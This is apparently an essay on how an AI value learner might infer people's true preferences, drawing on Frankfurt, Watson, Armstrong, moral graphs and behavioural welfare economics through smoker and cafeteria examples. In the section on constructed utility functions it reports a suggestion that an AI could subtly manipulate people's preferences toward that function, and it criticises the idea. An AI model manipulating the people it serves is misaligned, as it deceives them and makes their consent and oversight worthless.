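People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to understand them better by feeling their craving, but does not want to take the drug. Frankfurt therefore singles out "second-order volitions", the second-order desires in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act.

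He then compares two addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates the addiction and wants the desire to abstain to win. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also feel torn between taking the drug and abstaining, but doesn't care which desire wins. The wanton may still reason carefully about how to get the drug. Frankfurt says that by siding with the desire to abstain, the unwilling addict makes it more truly his own and can sensibly say that he takes the drug against his will.

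An assistant that followed Frankfurt's distinction would help the unwilling addict to quit, but would have no such reason to help the wanton.

### One more desire

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a second-order desire should settle a conflict between desires, since it is itself just another desire in the conflict. A smoker who wants not to want cigarettes may not care much about that wish, or may even want to be rid of it. If we appeal to a third-order desire to settle the matter, we can ask the same question about that one.

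Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and replied that a person can end it by committing decisively to one desire, after which no further question arises. Watson found this arbitrary. If "commitment" only means refusing to consider higher levels, it doesn't explain why the desire the person stops at should take priority. If the commitment itself gives that desire priority, the levels are unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

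Watson thinks people usually ask what is most worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to act on. He therefore distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. Someone losing badly at squash may desire to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet but see nothing good in doing it. In Watson's account, a person's values are the principles and aims they would say make up a good life, if they were calm and not deceiving themselves.

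Watson contrasts two men who give up sex. One values it but finds celibacy more fulfilling, so he accepts a loss. The other believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and thinks he is losing nothing. A learner could draw the same distinction by asking the smoker whether they would miss smoking. If they would miss the company outside, an assistant that helps them quit should look for other ways to provide it. If they see nothing good in smoking, the only reason to have a cigarette is to stop the craving, which a nicotine patch may also do.

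### Where could the authority come from?

Frankfurt returned to the problem in his 1987 essay "Identification and Wholeheartedness", which Smith and Sayre-McCord (2014) cite in *Desires and Beliefs* as a development of his original idea. He compared reflection to checking a sum. A person could keep checking forever, but can reasonably stop once they are confident that another check would give the same answer. Likewise, a smoker who has thought hard about quitting can reasonably stop deliberating once they expect more thought to lead to the same conclusion.

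This is a good answer to the regress, but it brings Frankfurt closer to Watson. Being confident in a sum means believing that the answer is right. Likewise, if the smoker stops reflecting because they believe that quitting is right, the desire to quit gets its authority from their judgement, not from its position above another desire.

Michael Bratman, another philosopher, traces this authority to long-term plans and policies. A smoker with a policy of not smoking might tell friends about it, throw out the ashtrays and avoid certain bars. Because the policy organises so much of what the smoker does, Bratman thinks it represents the smoker's position better than a passing urge does. In Wallace's *Normativity and the Will*, people make a desire their own by approving of what it aims at, rather than of the desire itself. On this view, the smoker only needs an opinion about health and cigarettes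 to own or disown the desire to smoke.

None of these replies helps with people whose judgement somebody else has shaped. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the state conditions its citizens to be content with their place in society. Watson suggests that these citizens might well want to act on the desires they act on. They might also sincerely value their way of life in a calm moment. Watson admits in a footnote that the difficulty applies equally to his own theory.

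### Adding up the smoker's preferences

An AI system that acts for the smoker needs a procedure as well as a theory. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot show what someone wants, proposed a procedure in 2019. It starts from "partial preferences", the comparisons people make in their own mental models of a situation. Someone who thinks "I'd rather not go down that alley, in case I get mugged" is comparing two situations that differ in one respect and ignoring everything else.

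Armstrong acknowledges that treating such thoughts as the person's preferences is an assumption that the designers have to make. The procedure then has four steps:

1. The system identifies the person's partial preferences and how strongly they hold each one. It can ask about situations the person hasn't considered, but only with short questions, because a long and persuasive story could create a preference that wasn't there before.
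2. It groups similar preferences and extends them to new situations. A fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
3. It puts the weights on a common scale and adjusts them according to the person's meta-preferences.
4. It adds up the weighted preferences to get a single utility function.

The procedure also corrects for false beliefs. In Armstrong's example, someone wants to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected. The system would count their desires for happiness and respect, and would steer them away from the relationship if it would bring neither. It would similarly count the misinformed smoker's wish to be healthy.

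The reluctant smoker is a harder case. Suppose the smoker gives the pleasure of a cigarette a weight of 6 and health a weight of 4. These weights, and the ones below, are invented. Before any adjustment, the utility of buying a packet exceeds that of not buying one by

$$w_{\text{pleasure}} - w_{\text{health}} = 6 - 4 = 2$$

The smoker also wants not to want cigarettes, with a weight of 3. In a simplified example of the procedure, Armstrong subtracts a meta-preference's weight from the weight of any preference it counts against, stopping at zero. That would reduce the weight of pleasure to 3, and not buying would outweigh buying by 1.

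But suppose this wish comes partly from the smoker's parents, who always called smoking disgusting, and that the smoker would like to care less about their disapproval. This second wish is a preference about a meta-preference, and we can give it a weight of 2. The result now depends on which level the system applies first.

| Procedure | Weight of the wish not to want cigarettes when the system applies it | Adjusted weight of pleasure | Pleasure minus health | Result |
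|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all meta-preferences | Not applied | 6 | +2 | Buy |
| Start from the lowest meta-preference | 3 | 3 | −1 | Don't buy |
| Start from the highest meta-preference | 1 | 5 | +1 | Buy |

In the second row, the wish not to want cigarettes acts at full strength before anything reduces it. In the third row, the smoker's feelings about their parents first reduce that wish from 3 to 1, so it lowers pleasure by only 1.

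Armstrong would start from the top. Each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it, which prevents loops. Otherwise "I want my values to be simple", which is itself a simple value, could keep increasing its own weight. Even with the order fixed, small differences matter. If the smoker's wish to care less about their parents has weight $m$, and $m$ is no more than 3, buying wins by

$$6 - (3 - m) - 4 = m - 1$$

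The system therefore recommends buying if $m$ is above 1 and not buying if $m$ is below 1. Probably no one could measure such a wish that precisely.

People may also have preferences about the procedure. A philosopher might want higher-level preferences to count for more, and Armstrong would let this change how the system combines the rest. But the system needs a method for combining these procedural preferences too, and its designers have to choose one. Armstrong describes several of these choices as arbitrary and hopes they won't matter much, because any sensible version should avoid disasters. This is plausible for a preference as strong and widespread as not wanting everyone to die, but less so for the smoker, whose desires are closely balanced.

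The procedure doesn't resolve Watson's objection. A wish not to want cigarettes enters the calculation as one more preference with a weight, just as Watson described. The wish can change the weight of other preferences only because the designers designed the procedure to allow this.

### Nothing to check the answer against

When two versions of the procedure disagree about the smoker, there may be no fact about which one matches what the smoker really wants. A physical description of the smoker's brain doesn't list preferences. To get preferences, someone has to describe the smoker in terms of wants and beliefs, and there is more than one way to do that. Once the designers have chosen a description and a procedure, they have no separate set of true preferences to compare the result with.

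Armstrong accepts this, and so writes of "synthesising" or constructing a person's utility function. The aim is an adequate result, since Armstrong doesn't think a perfect one exists. Some results can still be clearly wrong. Suppose a system noticed that people dislike pain and that relationships are sometimes painful, and so ended all human contact. Nearly everyone strongly prefers not to be totally alone, so the system would have constructed their utility functions badly.

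This answer does not settle the smoker's case, because both "buy" and "don't buy" are adequate by that standard. It also means a system should not tell the smoker it has discovered their true preferences. Armstrong expects most people would reject such a claim anyway, because they dislike having values imposed on them.

Armstrong suggests involving people in constructing the function, which might make them more willing to accept it. He also suggests that designers who were confident the function was safe might want the AI to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. People's acceptance would then be worthless as evidence, because the AI would have caused it. If they discovered the manipulation, they would also have good reason to stop trusting the AI.

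### What people pay attention to when they choose

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, start from people's choices instead of their desires about desires. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want to know that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a close conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something the person cares about beyond getting dinner.

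Klingefjord and colleagues describe a value by listing what a person attends to when making a choice based on it. This can distinguish values that share a name. Two people may both say they value honesty, but one may look for weak points in the evidence for a claim, while the other looks for ways a listener could misunderstand it. They record each list on a "values card" with a title and a short summary.

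They also need a way to compare values. A person considers value A wiser than value B in some context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need B there. A may clarify what mattered about B, or balance it with something else that matters. Suppose someone takes smoking breaks because they value getting away from their desk, then realises they actually valued talking to colleagues. If they now choose breaks for the conversation and no longer need the old criterion, the new value is wiser for them in that context.

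A moral graph is a diagram of many such comparisons. Each point is a value, and an arrow from one value to another means that most people asked about the pair considered the second wiser in a given context, such as "when advising someone in distress".

### A trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues, with support from OpenAI, tried this method on 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. The others concern a ten-year-old who won't do his homework and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

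A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about how an AI should respond. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good the rule was meant to protect, or about a time when they had made a similar choice. The chatbot turned their answers into a values card, which they could edit. 97% of participants completed a card.

Next, each participant read three short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. The whole process took participants a median of 15 minutes and produced a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. One arrow points from giving users a list of different viewpoints to helping them put their own understanding into words.

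The graph contained only one small loop, in which each value was judged wiser than the one before. In about 4% of cases, the researchers found no way to reconcile two values and left the conflict out. To find the wisest values in each context, they used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. If one person considers A wiser than B, and another considers D wiser than A, both judgements raise D's score.

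About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The second question may have been easy to agree with, because the researchers showed people their value between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, so everyone who answered it saw their value ranked above another.

The researchers also tested whether values applied beyond the question that had prompted them. Participants selected values from the same question 38.2% of the time and values from other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues read this as evidence that values carry over to new situations. But they had chosen which values to show each participant partly by similarity to the participant's own. People may have selected both kinds equally often because both resembled what they had already written.

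In 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is an encouraging example of a method finding relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance. But it is only one example, and the 60 interviews produced 20 different values, with Informed Autonomy coming up in about 13 interviews (22%).

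The biggest weakness is the stories, which GPT-4 wrote to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A simple check would be to write two stories about each pair of values, one for each direction of change, and show them to different people. If both groups said the character had become wiser, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than people's judgement about values.

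### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman later worked with a larger group of researchers to propose a general approach based on "thick models of value". These models include some account of what a value is and how it relates to other values. Preference rankings and bare written instructions such as "be helpful" lack such an account.

They criticise attempts to repair preference rankings by adding meta-preferences or removing choices made under the influence of addiction. Someone has to decide which conditions count as addiction and which meta-preferences deserve to win, and the ranking cannot supply the answer. Armstrong's procedure illustrates this well, since the designers have to decide how levels interact. The researchers propose to make such decisions openly, and they describe four ways to do so:

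- Designers can restrict what a value may be about. They might exclude "acquiring wealth", for example, because people want wealth for the sake of something else.
- They can require a link to real life, such as a difficult moral situation from which someone learned the value.
- They can ask what function a value serves. Honesty, for instance, is useful to many kinds of people in many situations.
- They can require a new value to improve on an old one. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the other person, which explains when each should come first.

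The fourth is the most relevant to disowned desires because it can help distinguish learning from mere change. If someone used to value career success and now values time with friends, a ranking records only that the order has changed. A thick model would also record whether the person can explain what the old value missed, which someone who had given in to pressure might be unable to do.

The restrictions could also remove too much. The researchers want to separate values from "tastes, fleeting fads, addictions", but the contented smoker may simply like the taste of tobacco. This liking isn't an ideal or a gain in wisdom, but it still matters to the smoker. Watson makes a similar point about food and sex. People value these partly because they have appetites for them, and most would think they had lost something if tasteless capsules removed hunger and replaced meals. A thick model that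 discarded tastes along with addictions would give an assistant no reason to buy a person's favourite cake.

The proposal's supporters describe it as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The main one they discuss is the trial of the moral graph.

### Does asking about wisdom answer Watson?

The moral graph avoids part of Watson's objection. It is built by asking people what they look for when deciding what to do, rather than which desires they want to have, and Watson thought practical reflection usually starts with the question of what to do. It also requires more than approval, because one value has to clarify or balance another. People can disagree about whether it does and give reasons, whereas a bare second-order desire gives them nothing comparable to discuss.

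By the definition, a value is wiser for a person who has learned to choose by it and no longer needs the old one, but the trial's participants judged a fictional character who had supposedly made that change. Many of them had probably never lived by either value. Their votes may be a sensible basis for deciding how a public chatbot should answer a stranger, which was the purpose of the trial, but they are weaker evidence about any particular person. Even if most Americans considered health a wiser basis than pleasure for deciding whether to smoke, the contented smoker could still reasonably disagree.

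Some of the agreement in the graph may exist because the interviews turned disputed claims into values that hardly anyone would reject. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes participants who began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they paid attention to things like whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more experience of life. They may well care about that, but someone who believes that God forbids abortion also holds a view about what the girl should do, and the card about mentors leaves that view out.

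Klingefjord and colleagues checked whether people who started with more ideological answers felt less well represented by their values, and found no correlation. This counts against the worry that the interviews forced values on people. But it doesn't show that the cards captured everything these people thought important, because they could recognise a card as theirs and still want to add the claim it omitted.

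### Guilt and other people's approval

A desire that someone disowns can reflect their values better than the moral attitude that condemns it. Watson describes people who have learned to regard divorce as wicked. They feel guilty at the thought of leaving a marriage, even when they see no good reason to stay. Their attitude sounds like a moral judgement, but they have only absorbed it from their upbringing. Watson concludes that it isn't one of their values, and that a person's considered judgement may favour pleasure over the rules they grew up with.

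Armstrong's procedure could seriously harm the man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil. If his desires have a weight of 6 and his wish to be rid of them has a weight of 6 or more, the subtraction reduces the weight of his desires to zero. The system would then assign no value to a sexual relationship, even though he might later have rejected what he was taught. Armstrong has suggested giving more weight to ordinary preferences when someone's meta-preferences are bad, or confident but ignorant. That could protect this man, but someone has to recognise which meta-preferences fit that description.

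Social pressure can also distort a moral graph. An interviewer can ask what someone attends to in their own life, but a person who has always felt guilty may sincerely answer that they look for chances to resist temptation. If most people in a community share that guilt, they may also agree that doing so is wise, and their votes would then record the pressure as something they had all learned.

Watson points out that a strong desire can temporarily change what people think is worthwhile, and guilt may well do the same. A learner could therefore ask the smoker about quitting on several occasions, including some when the smoker has neither a craving nor a recent lapse to regret. It could ask both in private and with the family present, and ask whether the smoker would still want to quit if nobody else ever found out about the smoking. Secrecy would remove a reason such as "my parents would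 be ashamed" but not "it's bad for my lungs".

Even then, the second answer doesn't necessarily indicate distortion. Some people value their parents' good opinion and would endorse acting on it. The smoker in the example doesn't, or not entirely, and the result depends on how strongly they want to be free of that concern. A learner that detected this could leave the utility function unfinished and ask the smoker about their parents before saying anything about cigarettes.

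## Can a learning system tell a mistaken preference from a real one?

The misinformed smoker buys cigarettes because of a false belief, not a desire they disown. A learner shouldn't take those purchases at face value, but if it corrected every choice it found puzzling, it would overrule people who know what they are doing. It can't tell errors from goals by behaviour alone, so it needs some other ground for calling a choice a mistake. Economists have argued for more than twenty years about what that ground could be.

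### How economists purify preferences

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes experiments in which people's choices changed for no good reason. In one, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug first and could sell it back set a median price of $7.12. In another, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same.

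People who had just received a mug valued it at $7.12, while people without one valued it at $3.12. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to double its value, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Many behavioural economists respond with preference purification. They treat the inconsistency as a sign of error, reconstruct the preferences the person would have had without errors of reasoning, and use those to measure welfare. This is sometimes easy. Energy companies may sell the same product at different prices, and customers often fail to find the cheapest tariff, but we can safely assume they would rather pay less. When someone chooses between an apple and a Mars bar, no comparable fact shows which one they would prefer if they reasoned without error.

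Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a method for harder cases, such as when a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers conflict with expected utility theory. The method fits a model that includes common biases to those answers, then removes the biases and chooses a treatment based on the preferences that remain.

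The Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, illustrates this. Each gamble below pays out according to which of 100 lottery tickets is drawn.

| Ticket | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | Nothing | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4, so under expected utility theory they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 the same as Gamble 4. A consistent person would therefore pick Gambles 1 and 3, or Gambles 2 and 4.

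The model that Bleichrodt and colleagues used explains the usual answers by giving each probability $p$ a decision weight $w(p)$. The pattern can appear when

$$w(1.00) - w(0.99) \ \text{ is sufficiently greater than } \ w(0.11) - w(0.10)$$

The step from 99% to 100% feels bigger than the step from 10% to 11%. To purify the preferences, the doctor would replace $w(p)$ with $p$, which makes both steps equal.

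Infante and colleagues ask where the error was. The experimenters told people the probabilities, and anyone could have repeated them correctly. People chose as if they held false beliefs, but a model can fit their choices without describing how they reasoned. Removing a term from the model therefore doesn't necessarily correct an error in their thinking.

### A rule that leaves conflicts alone

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a more cautious rule. They separate the options from the "ancillary conditions" of a choice. These are features that may affect what a person does but should not matter to someone choosing on that person's behalf, such as the order of a list. Option $x$ then counts as better than option $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

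$$x\,P^*\,y \ \text{ if and only if } \ y \notin C(X,d) \ \text{ for every } (X,d) \in G \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

Here $X$ is a set of options, $d$ is the conditions, and $C(X,d)$ is the set of options the person would be willing to choose. $G$ is the collection of choice situations that count as evidence.

Suppose one person behaves like both groups of students. They prefer the mug to $2 and prefer $8 to the mug, whether they are choosing or selling. At $5, they take the money if they are choosing but keep the mug if they already have it. The rule ranks the mug above $2 and below $8 but does not rank it against $5, a gap that Bernheim and Rangel accept.

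Their rule also can't rank options in a cycle. A person offered $a$, $b$ and $c$ has to choose one, but if the rule ranked $a$ above $b$, $b$ above $c$ and $c$ above $a$, they could never choose any of them, since a better option would always be available.

The rule depends on what people are willing to choose, but a value learner usually has only a noisy record of what they did. Each of the three smokers walked past the kiosk once, so applying the rule literally would leave buying and not buying unranked for all of them. The Boltzmann rule gives every option some chance of being chosen, so a long enough record would leave almost nothing ranked. A developer would have to decide how rare a choice must be before it counts as noise.

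Bernheim and Rangel also allow economists to remove choices from $G$ if the person misunderstood the options. In their example, someone picks $x$ after hearing the options described, but picks $y$ when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, or that the person is blind, we should trust the choice of $x$. A simple test showing that the person overlooked something important can also be enough. They call a choice a mistake if the person misunderstood the options and the choice conflicts with those the person makes when they understand the options.

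Asking people which of their own choices should count doesn't settle which ones are mistaken, because their answers need judging too. Suppose someone decides on Monday to have fruit on Tuesday, but takes cake when Tuesday comes. If we ask on Monday which decision to respect, the person is still a day away from the cake, so the answer can't show whether decisions made in advance are better. Asking which answers to trust would only give us another answer to judge.

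### Joe in the cafeteria

The best-known example in this debate is a cafeteria described by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices. Customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter, and the director has to put something at the front. Thaler and Sunstein want the director to arrange the food so that customers are better off by their own judgement.

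Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. To find out which he really prefers, they introduce SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also has perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake.

None of this necessarily settles for him how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If his reasons don't settle it, he has no overall preference, but he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. He breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking it, so he may choose just as Joe does.

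If a rational person must settle on one ranking and keep to it, SuperReasoner could pick one arbitrarily. But the director would have no way to discover which one he would pick, and it wouldn't be a preference Joe already had.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats each person as an inner rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts before they become choices. Economists don't believe this literally, but they use psychology to explain only the departures from consistency and take the consistent preferences for granted. A psychologist can explain both of Joe's choices by what caught his attention, without mentioning a correct preference.

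One possible defence is that the inner agent is the slow, reflective part of human thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that reflection probably evolved to support older, automatic processes. It may be good at helping with difficult decisions but unable to produce a full set of preferences on its own.

### Hausman's reply

Hausman, who had defended purification as a way to get better evidence about welfare, denied that it needs an inner agent. He found the critique persuasive only where it repeated the familiar worries that it is hard to find out what people would prefer without their errors, and that acting on the answer may not respect their autonomy.

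Hausman also described a version of Joe who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. He took these facts about the actual Joe as evidence that Joe prefers fruit.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered by adding to Joe's story. He cares about health, but he also values small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror and not hungry. But if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Hausman needs a reason to trust what Joe prefers at the mirror over what he prefers at the counter. Asking Joe which preference reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when asked.

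Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues point out that for some pairs of options, people choose one but put a higher price on the other. Neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method.

Hausman is right that ordinary facts about a person can support a correction. If Joe regretted the cake wherever he was, including at the counter, and never regretted the fruit, we could reasonably conclude that the cake was a mistake. Regret in only one setting is much weaker evidence. Infante and colleagues also argue that there may be no hidden preference to find, however good the evidence, which is a stronger point than the two familiar worries.

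### Consistency without an inner agent

A later defence of purification avoids relying on the inner agent by looking at how a person's attitudes fit together. On this view, Joe's purified preferences are the ones he would have if his attitudes were consistent and otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones. It doesn't matter what mental process, if any, would produce them.

Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this requires choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake. These attitudes clash, but a single change removes the clash: Joe could intend to choose fruit instead of cake.

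Dropping the intention to stay healthy would also make Joe consistent. A defender can sensibly answer that health is usually good for people, which favours keeping the intention, but this argument relies on a belief about what is good for people in general, not on consistency. In the more detailed version of the example, Joe also need not be inconsistent, since he can intend to stay healthy on the whole and still accept an occasional cake.

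*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) proposes that a choice expresses someone's values if it fits a plan based on a stable commitment they care about. If Joe has such a plan, a learner has a reason to favour it over a choice prompted by the display. The paper acknowledges that people make many choices without such a plan.

### Mistakes about means

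Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains how a preference can be mistaken by a person's own standards even if nobody has an inner agent. She begins with a dilemma for anyone who wants to purify preferences. If purified preferences are in people's minds, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against what they actually prefer, which is hard to believe of people who give the usual answers to the Allais gambles. But if they are only hypothetical, they may not reflect what someone wants now. Someone might not want to read if they knew everything, but this doesn't tell us whether they want a book today.

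Thoma's solution is to start from what people want for its own sake. Most preferences between options are judgements about how to get those things, so they can be wrong by the person's own values. The misinformed smoker wants to be healthy, and buying cigarettes works against that.

People's basic desires are often too vague to settle a trade-off, so several rankings of the options may fit them equally well. Thoma therefore defends Bernheim and Rangel's rule. Under this rule, a choice that never reverses suggests that one option serves the person's desires better, while a choice that reverses suggests that those desires don't settle which option is better. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) similarly thinks that people probably combine the things that matter to them only when they have to choose or answer a question.

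The dispute continues. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* rejects the claim that the inner-agent objection defeats informed preference satisfaction theories. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) report that economists still have no agreed method and argue that economists should state which values they rely on.

The critique succeeds against any method meant to recover one true ranking from inconsistent choices, but it doesn't rule out every correction. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that the energy customers made a mistake. A learner can correct a choice when it has specific evidence, beyond the inconsistency itself, that the person misjudged how to get what they wanted.

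Sometimes a system needs a single ranking anyway. The doctor has to treat the unconscious patient, and a reward model has to give every answer a score. Infante and colleagues allow this as "regularisation", which means tidying data to fit a model. An economist who studies where unemployed people live may have to assign one home to someone who has two. That is acceptable as long as nobody claims to have discovered the person's real home. Developers could likewise use a reward model's scores for close calls without claiming to have discovered people's real preferences.

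### A false belief

Before a learner calls the misinformed smoker's purchases a mistake, it should check whether the smoker misunderstood the options despite having access to the right information, and whether the smoker would otherwise have chosen differently. Under Bernheim's test, as Thoma describes it, a choice that meets both conditions is mistaken.

The smoker probably meets the first condition, since the packet carries a health warning. A learner could check by asking what the smoker thinks smoking does to their lungs. It could also use bets to detect false beliefs, as the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin suggest for false beliefs in general. A smoker who would bet that smokers get lung cancer no more often than other people has a false belief about smokers, although they might think differently about their own risk.

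The second condition is harder to check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two smokers both believe smoking is harmless, but the true expected harm would count as −4 for each of them. One gets 3 from the pleasure of smoking and the other gets 6.

| Pleasure | Value of smoking as the smoker sees it | Value with the true risk | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −1 | Yes |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | No |

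Both smokers are wrong about the facts, but only one of them would stop after learning the truth. The most direct way for the learner to find out which one is to tell them both the facts. This also solves the problem, because each smoker can then decide whether to stop or carry on. They can also check the facts in case the learner has them wrong.

A smoker who keeps buying cigarettes after hearing about lung cancer may think the pleasure is worth the risk, may not believe the warning, or may be finding it hard to quit. The learner should ask why before concluding that the smoker doesn't care about health.

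A learner needs less evidence to revise what it infers about a smoker's values than to refuse to order their cigarettes, which is a much more serious intervention. Once it has good evidence of the false belief, it should stop treating the purchases as a sign that the smoker cares little about health. Thoma notes that people who object to overriding someone's goals might equally object to overriding their choice of means. An assistant can avoid most of that objection by giving the smoker the facts and leaving the decision to them.

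### A slip

Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know the traffic comes from the right. Nobody concludes that they want to be hit by a car, because we can see which way they looked, and the same people avoid traffic whenever they are paying attention.

A bystander who has a few seconds should shout a warning. If there is no time for that, the bystander can reasonably grab the visitor's arm, because the harm can't be undone and the visitor would almost certainly agree. Both conditions matter, because a system that intervened based only on being fairly sure of someone's agreement would interfere constantly, often over trivial matters.

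An AI assistant will usually have time to ask whether an unusual request is a mistake. Suppose someone who has ordered one packet of cigarettes a day for a year orders eleven. They may have pressed a key twice, or they may be going on a trip. The assistant could find out with a single question. If it silently changed the order to one packet and the person was going on a trip, they wouldn't have enough cigarettes.

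A developer who suspects that an annotator clicked on the wrong answer could also ask the annotator to compare both answers again. This would be better than showing only the chosen answer and asking the annotator to confirm it, because people in the choice-blindness experiments often defended choices they had never made. If asking isn't possible, the developer can leave the comparison out. Reversing the label would require evidence that the annotator preferred the other answer, which a suspicious click doesn't provide.

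The reluctant smoker's purchases are not slips in this sense, because a reminder to pay attention would not resolve a conflict between desires.

### A trade-off that looks odd

The fact that many observers would weigh pleasure against risk differently from the contented smoker is not evidence that the smoker's preference is mistaken. To justify a correction, the learner would need to find a false belief or a slip behind the choice, and it would then be correcting that belief or slip rather than a mistaken preference.

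An unusual choice is still a good reason to ask a question. If the smoker answers "I exercise, so it can't hurt me", the learner has found a false belief. If the answer is "It's the only time I see my colleagues", the learner has found a reason missing from its model. If the smoker says they know the risks and enjoy smoking, the learner should accept this and adjust its estimate of how much the pleasure matters to them.

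When someone's trade-offs conflict, the learner can show them the conflict. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the usual answers to the Allais gambles when he first saw the problem, even though his own theory ruled them out. After laying the gambles out by ticket, as in the table above, he changed his mind about Gambles 3 and 4 and felt that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues reply that Savage could have reflected differently and revised his other choice instead. He was willing to live with his new preference, but that doesn't mean he had held it all along. A learner that shows people their conflicting choices should therefore record any change as a new decision, and let them keep the conflict if they see nothing wrong with it.

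Joe may not know that the display affects him, so an assistant that lists his lunch options could tell him. It could also vary the order from day to day. If he scrolls past the cake to order fruit on most days, the assistant has good evidence that he prefers fruit. If he keeps ordering whatever is at the top, it has learned very little about which he prefers, and it could ask him how he would like the list arranged.

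## May preferences be discounted because of their origin or motive?

Suppose the contented smoker used to be a reluctant one. They tried and failed to quit four times, and eventually stopped wanting to. They know the risks, enjoy smoking and regret nothing, so a learner looking for false beliefs or slips would find none. Some people would still give this preference less weight, since the smoker has it only because quitting was too hard.

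Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested that a preference's origin or motive can be a reason to discount it, even if the preference involves no mistake. The person may have adapted to a lack of options, or may be acting out of malice or envy. Evolution may explain why they value something, or an AI system may have caused them to want it.

### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, so he decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), Jon Elster named the general pattern "adaptive preference formation". An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to limited options. The fox is also wrong about the grapes, but he could have adapted without any false belief by losing his taste for them.

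Elster criticises utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. Under their standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them out of reach. Elster adds that if people could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them and the standard would give no guidance. He also thinks the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

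*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) describes a case that Amartya Sen drew attention to. In 1944, after the Bengal famine, widows in India suffered more malnutrition and related illness than widowers. Yet only 2.5% of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of the widowers. The widows were used to going without. A government that sent doctors wherever people were least satisfied would have sent them to the men, and so would an AI system that tried to maximise reported satisfaction.

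In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Martha Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought abuse was painful and bad, but also that women had to put up with it. After leaving, she came to see the abuse as a violation of her rights, and she now helps other women report their husbands to the police.

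### When adapting makes sense

Everyone adapts their preferences to some extent. Most children who dream of being the world's best opera singer or basketball player grow up to want something else, and nobody distrusts their new ambitions. A theory of adaptive preferences has to distinguish these cases from that of the widows.

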